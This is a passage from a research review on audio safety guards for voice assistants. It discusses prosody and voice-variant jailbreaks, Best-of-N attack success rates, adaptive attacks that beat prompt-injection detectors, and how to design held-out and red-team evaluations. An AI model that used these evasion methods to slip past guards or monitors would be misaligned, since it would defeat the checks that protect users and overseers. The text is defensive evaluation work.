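Transcription errors had a clearer effect. On the full set, a text-only LLaMA model had a sensitivity of 0.457 with exact transcripts, well above the audio-language models that Ivry and Watanabe tested. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 when it read transcripts from the large version of Whisper, although Whisper got only about 2 per cent of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that so few words in a dialogue reveal harm that a handful of errors can remove the evidence.

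That is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. With the smaller, less accurate version of Whisper, the judge's sensitivity was about the same, at 0.288. Both versions may have changed something else, such as the punctuation. Sensitivity is also a difference between two scores, so it would fall if the judge rated the safe dialogues as less safe, even if its ratings of the unsafe ones did not change.

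Gemini's results suggest that audio may be more useful when the transcript is poor. With exact transcripts, Gemini put all five levels of severity in the right order. With transcripts from the large Whisper model, it ordered only 40 per cent of the pairs correctly, but this rose to 80 per cent when it also received the audio. Its sensitivity fell to 0.015 with or without the audio, so the audio helped it rank unsafe dialogues but not distinguish them from safe ones. The synthetic dialogues had no added noise or echo. These would make the transcripts worse, which might make the audio more useful, but they might also degrade the audio.

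### The same words, delivered differently

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, tested whether delivery alone changes how an assistant responds to harmful requests. They synthesised 95 requests in a neutral style and in five others, without changing the words. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of the 95 neutral versions and to between 28 and 38 in each of the other styles. All but one of those styles used the same voice as the neutral version. Adding emotional wording but keeping the delivery flat led to only 11 harmful answers.

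GPT-4o was less affected. It gave a harmful answer to at least one of the six versions for 15 of the 95 requests (16 per cent), compared with about 2 per cent for neutral speech alone. Some of that increase comes from having six attempts.

These systems are older assistants, not guards, and the effect on a guard depends on its design. Qian and Li excluded requests whose transcripts changed noticeably, so a transcript guard should classify every version much the same way. A waveform guard receives different features each time and could become more or less likely to flag the request. Whatever the design, a miss matters more when the delivery is unusual, because Qwen2-Audio was then at least seven times as likely to give a harmful answer.

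Qian and Li also tested a filter that combines a check of the text with a check for unusual delivery. It cut the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the six versions from 46.3 to 6.3 per cent, and wrongly refused 2.8 per cent of 500 harmless emotional utterances. Removing the text check weakened the filter more than removing the delivery check. However, the text guard Llama Guard 3 was both part of the filter and one of the three judges used to identify harmful answers, so the results may overstate the filter's effectiveness.

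Qian and Li provide little evidence from real sound. Three people each recorded 20 requests in two of the styles, which led to harmful answers for 25 of the 60 recordings in one style and 19 of the 60 in the other, but Qian and Li give no figure for the same people speaking neutrally. They also played clips from a smartphone one metre away in a quiet room. The assistants gave fewer harmful answers than when they received the files directly, but Qian and Li published no counts, so the size of the drop is unknown.

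### Synthetic and recorded speech

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic speech, and there is reason to think that this favours transcript guards. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models invented answers to questions that a recording did not answer. When a synthesiser read the passages, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5 per cent of the questions. A cascade, which transcribed the recording and gave the text to a language model, did so for 2.5 per cent. When humans read the passages, the rates were nearly equal, at 69.8 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and 67.7 per cent for the cascade.

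Those two tests used different questions, but Nesterenko and colleagues also compared synthetic and human readings of the same passages. The cascade's error rate rose from 11.1 per cent with synthetic speech to 65.9 per cent with human speech, which they attribute to speech recognition, while Qwen2-Audio did about equally well with both. A transcript guard might not be affected as much, because detecting a harmful request is a different task from noticing that an answer is missing, and a better recogniser would make fewer mistakes. But a developer who tests such a guard only on synthetic speech could badly underestimate its errors.

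Other comparisons found much smaller gaps. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested two audio-language models on 100 mathematics questions recorded by three people. The models scored on average within about 2 points of their results on synthetic versions. Scores on *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, also differed by about 2 points between human and synthetic versions of the same small talk. These models process sound directly, so the results fit Nesterenko and colleagues' finding that the problem lies mainly in transcription.

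A prepared question read aloud is also easier to follow than ordinary talk. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) used spontaneous conversation, with its hesitations and unclear words. Models that answered in writing did 7.5 per cent better when synthetic speech replaced the human recordings, though the same models did 2.5 per cent worse when they answered aloud. Synthetic tests can also be too hard. In *SCENEBench* (2026), models were right about background sounds in 45.0 per cent of human recordings but only 13.6 per cent of synthetic clips. They did better on synthetic clips when asked how a noise moved, but the researchers had exaggerated the changes in loudness in those clips.

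Developers can find out which features missing from synthetic speech matter. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, made synthetic clips progressively more like their real counterparts in pitch, voice, recording channel and timing, then estimated how many real recordings each synthetic test set was worth. The same approach would suit guard models, since harmful requests are awkward to record in large numbers.

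Synthetic speech can also mislead a guard during training. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, built a waveform classifier for toxic speech from 19,745 recorded clips and 12,816 synthetic ones. For the synthetic clips, GPT-4o wrote harmlessly worded sentences, and a synthesiser read them in voices chosen to make the delivery sound toxic. If most of the synthetic clips were labelled toxic, the classifier could have learned to treat traces of the synthesiser as a sign of toxicity.

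The model was 86.3 per cent accurate on test clips from the same collection. On DeToxy-B, a separate set of recorded speech, a version trained the same way caught 80.9 per cent of the toxic clips but also flagged about 36 per cent of the harmless ones. Different labelling may explain some of these false alarms, because clips in DeToxy-B are labelled toxic only for their words, whereas Ba and colleagues also count toxic delivery. A test on harmless synthetic speech would help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the new recordings.

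### A precedent from fake-speech detection

Detectors of faked speech are designed to look for traces of a synthesiser, and they often lose accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives a baseline detector's error rates on three collections of recordings, before and after compression. These appear to be equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

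| Collection | Original (%) | Ordinary codecs, lowest quality (%) | WavTokenizer, a neural codec (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.34 | 7.97 | 21.10 |
| In-the-Wild | 8.28 | 25.13 | 43.31 |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.35 | 35.78 | 53.45 |

Errors were at least 24 times as common on Fake-or-Real and In-the-Wild as on ASVspoof, a standard research collection. Compression increased them further, though high-quality compression had little effect. Training with speech that had passed through another neural codec, BigCodec, lowered the average error rate on Fake-or-Real from 41.93 to 30.38 per cent, but raised it slightly on the original In-the-Wild clips, from 8.28 to 9.29 per cent. Such training can also lead a detector to treat compression as evidence of fakery and flag genuine callers on compressed lines.

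*RTCFake* provides material for testing such problems directly. It contains about 600 hours of speech sent through real calling platforms, with each transmitted clip paired with its original. Some platforms and kinds of noise are used only for testing. Guard developers could send labelled harmful and harmless requests through the same platforms.

Guards that rely on words will probably lose less accuracy than these fake-speech detectors. The detectors depend on faint details that compression can remove or imitate, whereas a request has to remain intelligible for the assistant to answer it. Guards that detect a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or a gunshot are more like the detectors, and any guard that has learned to recognise the synthesiser used in its training data is most like them.

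## Attackers who adapt to the guard

An attacker can respond to a refusal by looking for the conditions in which the guard is weakest, whereas traffic noise stays the same whether or not the guard blocks a request.

### Access, budget and goal

An attacker's options depend first on their access to the guard. An attacker who can only query the system sends audio and gets back an answer or a refusal, as any user does. Some systems also reveal the guard's score, so the attacker can see whether the last change helped even when the guard still blocks the request. An attacker may instead develop attacks on a similar model and hope they also work on the real guard. An attacker with the guard's full weights can calculate which changes to the input would lower the guard's score the most.

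Keeping a guard secret may not help much. Anyone can download VoiceSHIELD-Small. Kang and colleagues built AudioGuard from public models, so an attacker without access to AudioGuard can still practise on a similar system.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with a large budget, meaning many tries and plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence is not hard to break if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

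To succeed, an attacker needs a single input that the guard passes and the assistant answers harmfully. Getting past the guard alone is easy, since a harmless question about the weather would pass. Needing a harmful answer as well makes the attack harder, because if the attacker disguises or distorts a request so heavily that the guard can't recognise it, the assistant may not understand it either.

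### Attacks made for other models

A static attack set gives only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if attack *a* gets a harmful answer to request *i*, and 0 if it does not. If a tester tries the attacks in a set *S*, and the attacker can choose from a larger set *A* that includes all of them, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}s_i(a)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in S}s_i(a).$$

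The right-hand side is the share of requests for which at least one tested attack worked. The attacker's success rate, on the left, can't be lower than this, but the test doesn't show how much higher it is. The bound assumes that the attacker has the access the tested attacks require. A phone caller, for instance, can't use an attack that needs access to the guard's weights.

AudioGuard was 95.3 per cent accurate on AdvWave, whose attacks were developed against speech assistants rather than against AudioGuard. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) optimised their audio with full access to three open assistants: SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni. For GPT-4o's speech service, which they could only query, they refined each request using the replies and needed at most about 30 queries. AudioGuard appeared 16 months later, and Kang and colleagues report no attack tuned to it.

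AudioGuard's text classifier and Gemini 3 both judged the content of every AdvWave clip correctly, and GPT-Audio was right on 98.8 per cent. Changes that had stopped older assistants from refusing evidently did not hide the harmful requests from newer models. But if general models score almost perfectly without any training against the attack, the benchmark can't show whether AudioGuard would resist someone trying to beat it. SALMONN-Guard's good results on two unfamiliar families of attack can't show this for SALMONN-Guard either, because its developers also fixed those attacks in advance.

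### Twenty versions of each request

A Best-of-N attack tries up to *N* variants of a request and counts as a success if any one gets through. Feng and colleagues ran two such attacks with *N* = 20 on their ten assistants, with and without VoiceSHIELD-Small. In the acoustic version, they varied the language, accent, emotion and speed of the speech and the speaker's apparent age and sex. In the signal version, they kept the original English recording and edited the sound, for example by changing its pitch, adding noise or echo, or compressing it. They also tested the assistants without the guard but with a defensive prompt, which told them to refuse harmful spoken requests.

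| | No defence (%) | Guard (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one plain request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Attack success, 20 spoken variants | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Attack success, 20 signal edits | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Benign refusal | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The guard stopped 38 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the attacker had one try per request, but only about 4 per cent when the attacker could try 20 spoken variants. The 4 per cent figure is uncertain, because the attack did slightly better with the guard than without it on three of the ten assistants. A guard that can only block requests should never increase an attacker's success, so the results must vary by a point or two from run to run.

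Of the 2,000 clips that the acoustic attack's random search tried, 1,717 were in languages other than English, the only language VoiceSHIELD-Small was trained on. Garbled speech is unlikely to explain the guard's misses, because Feng and colleagues regenerated any spoken variant that Whisper transcribed too inaccurately.

The figures do not prove that the guard is nearly useless outside English, because the attacker can try 20 variants of each request and needs only one to succeed. Suppose three of the 20 would get a harmful answer from an undefended assistant, and the guard has a 38 per cent chance of catching each, as it did with plain English requests. It would stop all three only about 5 per cent of the time (0.38³). A guard that worked just as well in Korean as in English could therefore produce the same result. Publishing the guard's verdict on each clip, by language, would show whether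 it is weaker outside English.

The judging method may also have inflated the attackers' success rate. A language model labelled the replies, and each extra try gave it another chance to mislabel a harmless reply as harmful. If it did so for 0.5 per cent of replies, 20 tries would produce a false success for nearly 10 per cent of requests. However, the success rate under the same judge was only 2.2 per cent when attackers used 20 signal edits against the defensive prompt, so it can't often have mislabelled refusals as harmful. It may have made more mistakes with confused or off-topic replies.

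### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If every try had the same chance *p* of success and the tries were independent, an attacker would succeed within *N* tries with probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^N.$$

With the guard in place, *P* was 0.441 for 20 spoken variants. Solving for *p* gives

$$p=1-(1-0.441)^{1/20}\approx 0.029,$$

or about 2.9 per cent per try. A test that tried each request once could report a 2.9 per cent attack success rate for a system from which a patient attacker can extract harmful answers to nearly half of all requests.

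Real tries are not independent. Some requests are easier than others and some assistants comply more readily, so if one version of a request fails, other versions are more likely to fail too. The first of the 20 variants was the plain English clip, which succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time with the guard. Twenty independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time, well above the 44.1 per cent for spoken variants and the 18.9 per cent for signal edits. The signal edits probably did worse because they all altered a single recording, so the attempts were more alike.

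An invented example shows how differences between requests affect the estimate. Of 100 harmful requests, 20 have a 20 per cent chance of success per try, and the other 80 have a 0.1 per cent chance, so the average is about 4 per cent. Within 20 tries per request, about 21 requests succeed, compared with about 56 if every request had the average chance. The total is lower because most of the successful tries are repeat successes on the same easy requests. After 1,000 tries per request, the total reaches about 71, because a 0.1 per cent chance adds up over that many tries.

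The estimate of 2.9 per cent is therefore too low as an average chance per try, since 44.1 per cent success requires an average at least this high. It is also a poor basis for predicting success with more tries. At *N* = 100, it gives a success rate of about 95 per cent, which is probably too high.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better method (the lead author is a different Feng). They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large *N*, the success rate is then approximately

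$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The share of requests that survive every try shrinks as a power of *N*, much more slowly than the $(1-p)^N$ of the simple formula. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are almost immune, so extra tries add little. Using 100 tries per request on text assistants, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

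Fitting the exact version of their model to the guard's two results (4.4 per cent at one try and 44.1 per cent at 20) gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.66 and a predicted success rate of roughly 75 per cent at 100 tries. These estimates are rough because the fit sets two parameters from two numbers and assumes the plain English clip is typical of the variants.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a text assistant, and found that simple random changes to the wording were less successful than a more sophisticated attack at first, but more successful by the fifteenth try. Developers who compare guards or attacks on single tries could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

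Even 20 tries cover only about half of one per cent of the 3,780 combinations of language and voice that Feng and colleagues allowed, and they chose those combinations at random. An attacker who noticed which kinds of speech got through and concentrated on them would probably do better. The best protection would be a guard that gave the same verdict on every version of a request, because changing the voice or language would then gain the attacker nothing. A guard should behave this way if it judges meaning regardless of language and voice, as the optimists argue it does.

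### An earlier lesson from speech recognition

Researchers faced a similar problem in the 2010s with recordings that sound like one sentence to a person but that a speech recogniser transcribes as another. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested simple filters as a defence. The filters cut the success rate of a fixed attack on a recogniser of one-word commands from 84 per cent to about 3 per cent or less. But when the researchers designed attacks on full sentences to get past the filters, 90 to 100 per cent succeeded.

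Yang, Li and colleagues were more optimistic about a detector that transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the first half of the whole recording's transcript. The two should match in normal speech but often differ in a manipulated recording. The detector's AUC was about 0.93. When the researchers attacked it themselves, one attack succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. Another lowered the AUC to about 0.6 when the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording, but cutting at a random point restored much of the protection. The researchers concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

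Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then fooled both the recogniser and the detector 100 per cent of the time, even with random cuts. The detector barely made the attack harder, raising the median change to the sound wave from 41 to 46 units on a scale of more than 65,000. *WaveGuard* (2021), a later paper on audio defences, accepts that the detector is ineffective.

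Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the original test before running their own, because its unlimited attack often failed. An attacker who can distort a recording without limit should always succeed eventually, so the attack was probably a poor one. They re-examined 13 defences in all, mostly for image classifiers, and broke every one, although nearly all of the developers had already run adaptive tests. Developers who fail to break their own guard may likewise have used a poor attack.

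These attackers had the full weights, which most callers lack, but they had to keep their changes small enough to be hard to hear. Someone asking a voice assistant for help with a crime can use a strange voice or add obvious noise, as long as the assistant still understands.

### Text guards under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence on text guards. They attacked 12 defences for language models and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. Four of the 12 were separate detectors that screen text for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email to make the assistant act against its user. An automated search with access to each detector's score succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and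 Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard.

More than 500 people also competed to beat the defences. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case, even with limited feedback. Developers who test only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that people can find.

At least three of the four detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, much like VoiceSHIELD-Small. The detectors failed largely because successful injections often looked like ordinary business messages. In one, the attacker told the assistant that company policy required it to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A detector sensitive enough to catch that message would also flag many genuine ones.

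The results for text apply most directly to transcript guards. If an attacker finds wording that gets past the text classifier, a speech synthesiser can read it aloud, and a good recogniser will pass the same words to the guard. Speech also gives the attacker other options, such as causing recognition errors or changing the voice. A waveform guard has somewhat different weaknesses, but the attacker can still search for wording and delivery that lower its score.

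Audio guards may also do somewhat better. An injected instruction to delete a file can be harmless in another context, whereas a request for help with a poison is harder to disguise without losing the information the assistant needs to answer it. The search also relied on seeing the detector's score, which a voice service need not reveal. But hiding information may give only limited protection. Against MELON, a defence that relies partly on secrecy, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95 per cent with full knowledge.

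Training on more attacks may not solve the problem either. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, succeeded 2 per cent of the time on a static set and 96 per cent of the time under the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues argue that such training makes a model robust only if developers keep generating new attacks against it as it learns, and then only against attacks of the kind they generate. SALMONN-Guard and AudioGuard's text classifier both learned from examples prepared in advance.

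### The guard as one layer

Guard developers can reply that a guard is one layer among several, and is worth having if it makes attacks take more time and resources, even if it doesn't stop them all. The acoustic search took Feng and colleagues about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3.3 seconds for a plain request. Preparing the speech took about 43 of the 75 seconds, and querying the assistant and judging its replies took the rest.

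Most of that cost comes from the search, however, and an attacker would need the search against many assistants even without a guard. Dividing the time per request by the attack success rate gives the average time an attacker spends for each harmful answer, and comparing this figure with and without the guard shows how much the guard adds:

| Attack | Time per request (s) | Time per harmful answer, no guard (s) | Time per harmful answer, with guard (s) |
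|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.3 | 47 | 76 |
| Literal attack | 10.7 | 61 | 2,667 |
| Narrative framing | 11.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Content dilution | 11.2 | 68 | 74 |
| 20 spoken variants | 74.8 | 163 | 170 |
| 20 signal edits | 58.5 | 262 | 309 |

The last column is approximate because Feng and colleagues timed the attacks without the guard, which takes 0.14 seconds to check a clip. With the guard, literal attacks, which order the assistant to ignore its rules, took more than 40 times as long to get a harmful answer. But an attacker can switch to narrative framing and get one about every 74 seconds. That is more than double the 32 seconds the best attack took without the guard, but a minute or so of computer time is unlikely to deter a serious attacker.

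The acoustic search is slower, but it is useful to an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request and has failed with every other method. It takes 75 seconds per request, so an attacker with a few consumer graphics cards could run it on 100 requests in about two hours and expect around 44 harmful answers. A live telephone call would slow this down somewhat, since the caller would have to play the clips in real time and they average about seven seconds each.

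Rate limits and account bans could do more, because a search produces many suspicious requests and even a weak guard will probably notice some of them. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose each try has a 2.9 per cent chance of success and a 25 per cent chance of being flagged, which is about the share of plain harmful requests that VoiceSHIELD-Small appears to have caught. If the provider closes an account after its second flagged request, the attacker succeeds before the ban with probability

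$$1-\left(\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.029}\right)^2\approx 0.20.$$

The ban cuts the success rate from 44 to about 20 per cent per account. An attacker with three accounts raises it again to 48 per cent, so the value of the ban depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. The calculation also assumes that the guard flags 25 per cent of tries in every language, which is probably generous for a guard trained on English. The ban can't stop an attacker who runs an open model privately, because there is no account to close.

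Bans also make false alarms more serious. At the 0.15 per cent false-alarm rate that VoiceSHIELD-Small's developers reported, about one in 2,300 users would be banned after 20 harmless requests. At the roughly 15 per cent estimated for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, a user who asked 20 such questions would have an 82 per cent chance of being banned. A provider would need to review flagged accounts before closing them, or count only requests with very high scores towards a ban.

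The defensive prompt was much more effective than the guard against the acoustic search, cutting its success rate from 45.8 to 9.8 per cent. But it also made the assistants refuse nearly half of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which a service that handles medical or legal questions might find unacceptable. The prompt was also unreliable across assistants. With it in place, the search's success rate ranged from 1 to 23 per cent, and on the smaller version of MOSS-Audio the rate rose from 12 to 22 per cent when the prompt was added.

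Moreover, the search that the prompt resisted was random and not tailored to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested three prompt-based defences for text models with attacks tuned to each. Against two of them, attacks from a static set succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. The third, a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers, failed 96 to 98 per cent of the time. These were different prompts on different models, but the results are a reason to doubt that the 9.8 per cent would hold against an attacker who tailored attacks to the defensive prompt.

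Combining layers helps most when they fail on different inputs. Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the assistant's rate of unsafe replies gives the attack success rate only if their failures are independent. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs on which both fail, so the true rate could be much higher. Nasr and colleagues bypassed combinations of guards as well as single guards. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, and VoiceSHIELD-Small's success against literal attacks fits that view.

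Feng and colleagues did not test the guard and the defensive prompt together. If the two worked independently, the success rate of literal attacks would fall from 7.3 per cent with the prompt alone to about 0.2 per cent with both. The success rate of the acoustic search would fall only from 9.8 to about 9.4 per cent, and the refusal rate for benign requests would rise from 46 to about 55 per cent.

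## What held-out evaluation would need to show before deployment

Before releasing a product, a developer could test its guard model on a language, room or attack kept out of training. The guard should do about as well as on familiar ones if guards learn meaning, as optimists believe, and much worse if they mostly learn the peculiarities of their training data, as sceptics believe.

### What to keep out of training

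The easiest step is to divide the data by speaker and by script, so that no voice and no rewording of the same sentence appears in both training and testing. The test set also needs recordings of real people and speech from at least one synthesiser that produced none of the training speech. The developer should exclude a whole group of related languages from training, because holding out Croatian proves little if Bosnian stays in. The same applies to rooms, microphones and telephone networks. The developer should also exclude every clip from at least one family of attacks, such as all dialogue attacks.

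The test languages need to be held out only from the guard's safety training. Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni were trained on many languages before anyone built guards from them. The test is still valid, because people who expect guards to generalise expect them to benefit from what the base model learned. But developers should state which of the held-out languages the base model already handles well, or readers may assume from a good result in French that the guard will also work in Amharic.

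A developer will usually want to train the final guard on every available language, but can still test generalisation by training temporary versions that each leave out one language and testing each version on the language it missed. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), a study of how assistants represent refusal, applies this method to categories of harm. The researchers made 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken prompts in 14 categories. They held out each category in turn except drugs, which had only four pairs, too few to test alone. In a second test, they held out four categories at once. All the speech used one synthetic voice, so neither test covers new speakers.

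Holding out each of 17 languages in turn would take little compute for a guard with a small trainable part, such as VoiceSHIELD-Small. A large audio-language judge would need much more, so its developer might hold out four or five groups of languages instead.

### Choosing the threshold first

The developer should choose the threshold using data from the training conditions, then leave it alone during the held-out test. Kang and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. They ran AudioGuard on the three parts of their own benchmark at five thresholds, using the same value for sounds and for content:

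| Threshold | Speech (%) | Other sounds (%) | ElevenLabs (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| 0.5 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| 0.7 | 74.3 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| 0.9 | 33.2 | 62.9 | 25.1 | 40.4 |

The row for 0.5 is identical to AudioGuard's main published results, so those results use the threshold that performed best of the five on the test clips. Kang and colleagues may have started with 0.5 because it is the obvious default. Even if they picked it from this table, choosing among five settings on thousands of clips would inflate the accuracy only slightly.

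The bigger danger is that the best threshold changes in a new setting. If a telephone line lowered every score by 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would behave as 0.9 does in the table, and average accuracy would fall from 86.6 to 40.4 per cent. A tester who tuned the threshold on the telephone clips could lower it to 0.1 and report 86.6 per cent again, but accuracy for callers would still be 40.4 per cent if the deployed guard was set to 0.5. A developer can use different thresholds for different languages, but only if the guard identifies the language itself and the test includes its identification mistakes.

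Ranjan and colleagues correctly used validation data to choose a threshold of 0.2 for VoiceSHIELD-Small, but their published miss rates at that threshold differ. One table gives 2.33 per cent and another gives 2.00 per cent, a difference of one clip. The second table also includes miss rates of 1.55 and 5.56 per cent, which don't correspond to any whole number of clips out of 300. Their advice to use a lower threshold for financial transactions is based on a fall from 2.00 to 1.55 per cent, or one or two clips. Publishing the raw counts for each condition would let readers see how few clips separate the results.

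### How many harmful clips

VoiceSHIELD-Small missed 7 of 300 harmful clips in its developers' test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 1.1 to 4.7 per cent. So even for studio English, the test can't show whether the guard misses one harmful request in 90 or one in 21.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a guard's miss rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate is *p* and the clips are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* clips is $(1-p)^n$. For *p* = 0.01, that chance falls to 5 per cent when

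$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.$$

About 300 clips without a miss are therefore enough at 95 per cent confidence. Allowing one miss raises the number to about 475, and allowing two raises it to about 630.

These numbers are for a single condition. Kang and colleagues' benchmark has 17 languages. Testing each language in six acoustic settings against five attack families would require 510 combinations and about 153,000 harmful clips. If a single miss counted as failure, almost any guard would fail, because even one that missed only one harmful request in 10,000 would miss about 15 of the clips.

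A tester can record each clip once and play it through all six acoustic settings, which reduces the number of recordings to 25,500. The tester can also see which requests a guard catches in a quiet room but misses in a car.

Testing only some of the combinations saves much more. A tester can pair every language with every acoustic setting, which makes 102 pairs, and rotate the five attack families among them so that every language and every setting appears with every family. With 50 clips per pair, the total is 5,100, including 300 in each language, 850 in each setting and about 1,000 from each attack family. If the guard missed none of them, the test would show that its average miss rate is below 1 per cent for any one language, setting or family. But 50 clips without a miss show only that the rate in a single combination is below about 6 per cent, and the design leaves 408 combinations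 of language, setting and family untested.

Those untested combinations matter more because difficulties can interact. In Savoldi and colleagues' tests of assistants, adding ambient noise to a typed request raised the odds of a problematic reply 2.7 times as much in Spanish as in English. A two-stage test could find the worst interactions. The tester would first run 50 clips in each of the 510 combinations, which would almost certainly produce at least one miss in any combination with a true miss rate of 10 per cent. The tester would then run 300 new clips in each of the 20 where the guard did worst, for a total of 31,500 clips across both stages.

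The second batch has to be new because a guard will do badly on some combinations by chance. Even if it had a 1 per cent chance of missing each harmful request, it would probably miss about nine, or 3 per cent, in the worst of 510 combinations with 300 clips each.

All these figures assume that the clips are independent, which they aren't if one speaker records many of them. Suppose ten people record 30 clips each, and the guard's results on clips from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 clips are then worth only

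$$\frac{300}{1+29\times 0.1}\approx 77$$

independent ones. Catching all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 4 per cent. A developer learns more from 300 people who record one clip each.

The developer also needs to decide in advance which results would prevent release. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes "non-compensatory" safety gates, meaning that a good average can't make up for a critical failure. In a hypothetical example, missing a warning sign could prevent the release of a Somali-language service that follows up patients after surgery, despite good average results. Hussein gives no universal numerical limits and calls the framework an untested proposal. For a guard, the limits could depend on the harm. A developer might require a miss rate below 1 per cent for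 requests about weapons but accept 5 per cent for insults, which takes only 59 clips without a miss to demonstrate.

### Harmless speech and rare harm

False alarms need their own test, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in real use. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the guard has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

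$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a guard with the error rates that VoiceSHIELD-Small's developers measured would catch about 98 of the 100 harmful requests in a million. It would also flag about 1,545 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged requests would be harmful. Ranjan and colleagues report that the model is correct 99.66 per cent of the time when it labels a clip malicious, but nearly a third of their test clips were malicious.

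Even the 6 per cent is uncertain, because the false-alarm rate comes from one flagged clip out of 647. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.03 to 0.87 per cent. At the low end, about a quarter of flagged requests would be harmful, and at the high end about 1 per cent. For half of them to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent. Showing that the rate is below this level takes about 30,000 harmless clips without a false alarm, though harmless speech is much easier to collect than harmful speech.

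The test needs two kinds of harmless speech. The first is ordinary requests, in roughly the proportions that users make them, to estimate the false-alarm rate in use. The second is requests matched to the harmful clips, which help show what the guard is reacting to. For each harmful clip, the same person records a harmless request of similar length on the same device, and the tester adds the same noise, edits and typed text to both. A guard that only detects distortion would flag the harmless requests about as often as the harmful ones.

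Kang and colleagues did part of this with an English content test of 4,275 harmful items and 4,275 harmless ones that may trigger a guard, such as news reports or safety training. Matching the wording of harmful and harmless prompts can be difficult. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, the harmful prompts were natural commands while the harmless ones followed templates, so a classifier could partly separate them by style.

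### Rules for the attackers

Developers have often failed to break defences that other people then broke, so an outside team should run the adaptive test, using both human attackers and automated searches. Work on text assistants shows that outsiders can test on a large scale. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each scanned a week of user chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. The simulated users were not trying to beat a guard, but an attack team could use similar information to make its requests realistic.

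The evaluation needs two rounds of attacks with different levels of access. In the first, attackers use the same app or telephone line as any caller and see only an answer or a refusal. In the second, they also have the guard's weights and scores. If the guard resists attacks only in the first round, its protection depends on keeping the model secret.

Before they start, the developer and the attackers should agree on a budget of tries, working hours and computing time. Feng and colleagues stopped at 20 variants per request, but a fuller test would report success rates after 1, 20, 100 and 1,000 tries. The attackers can practise on one set of requests, but only their results on a second, unseen set should count. If every attack on 100 new requests fails, the success rate for that method and budget is below about 3 per cent. People should check the replies that an automated judge labels harmful.

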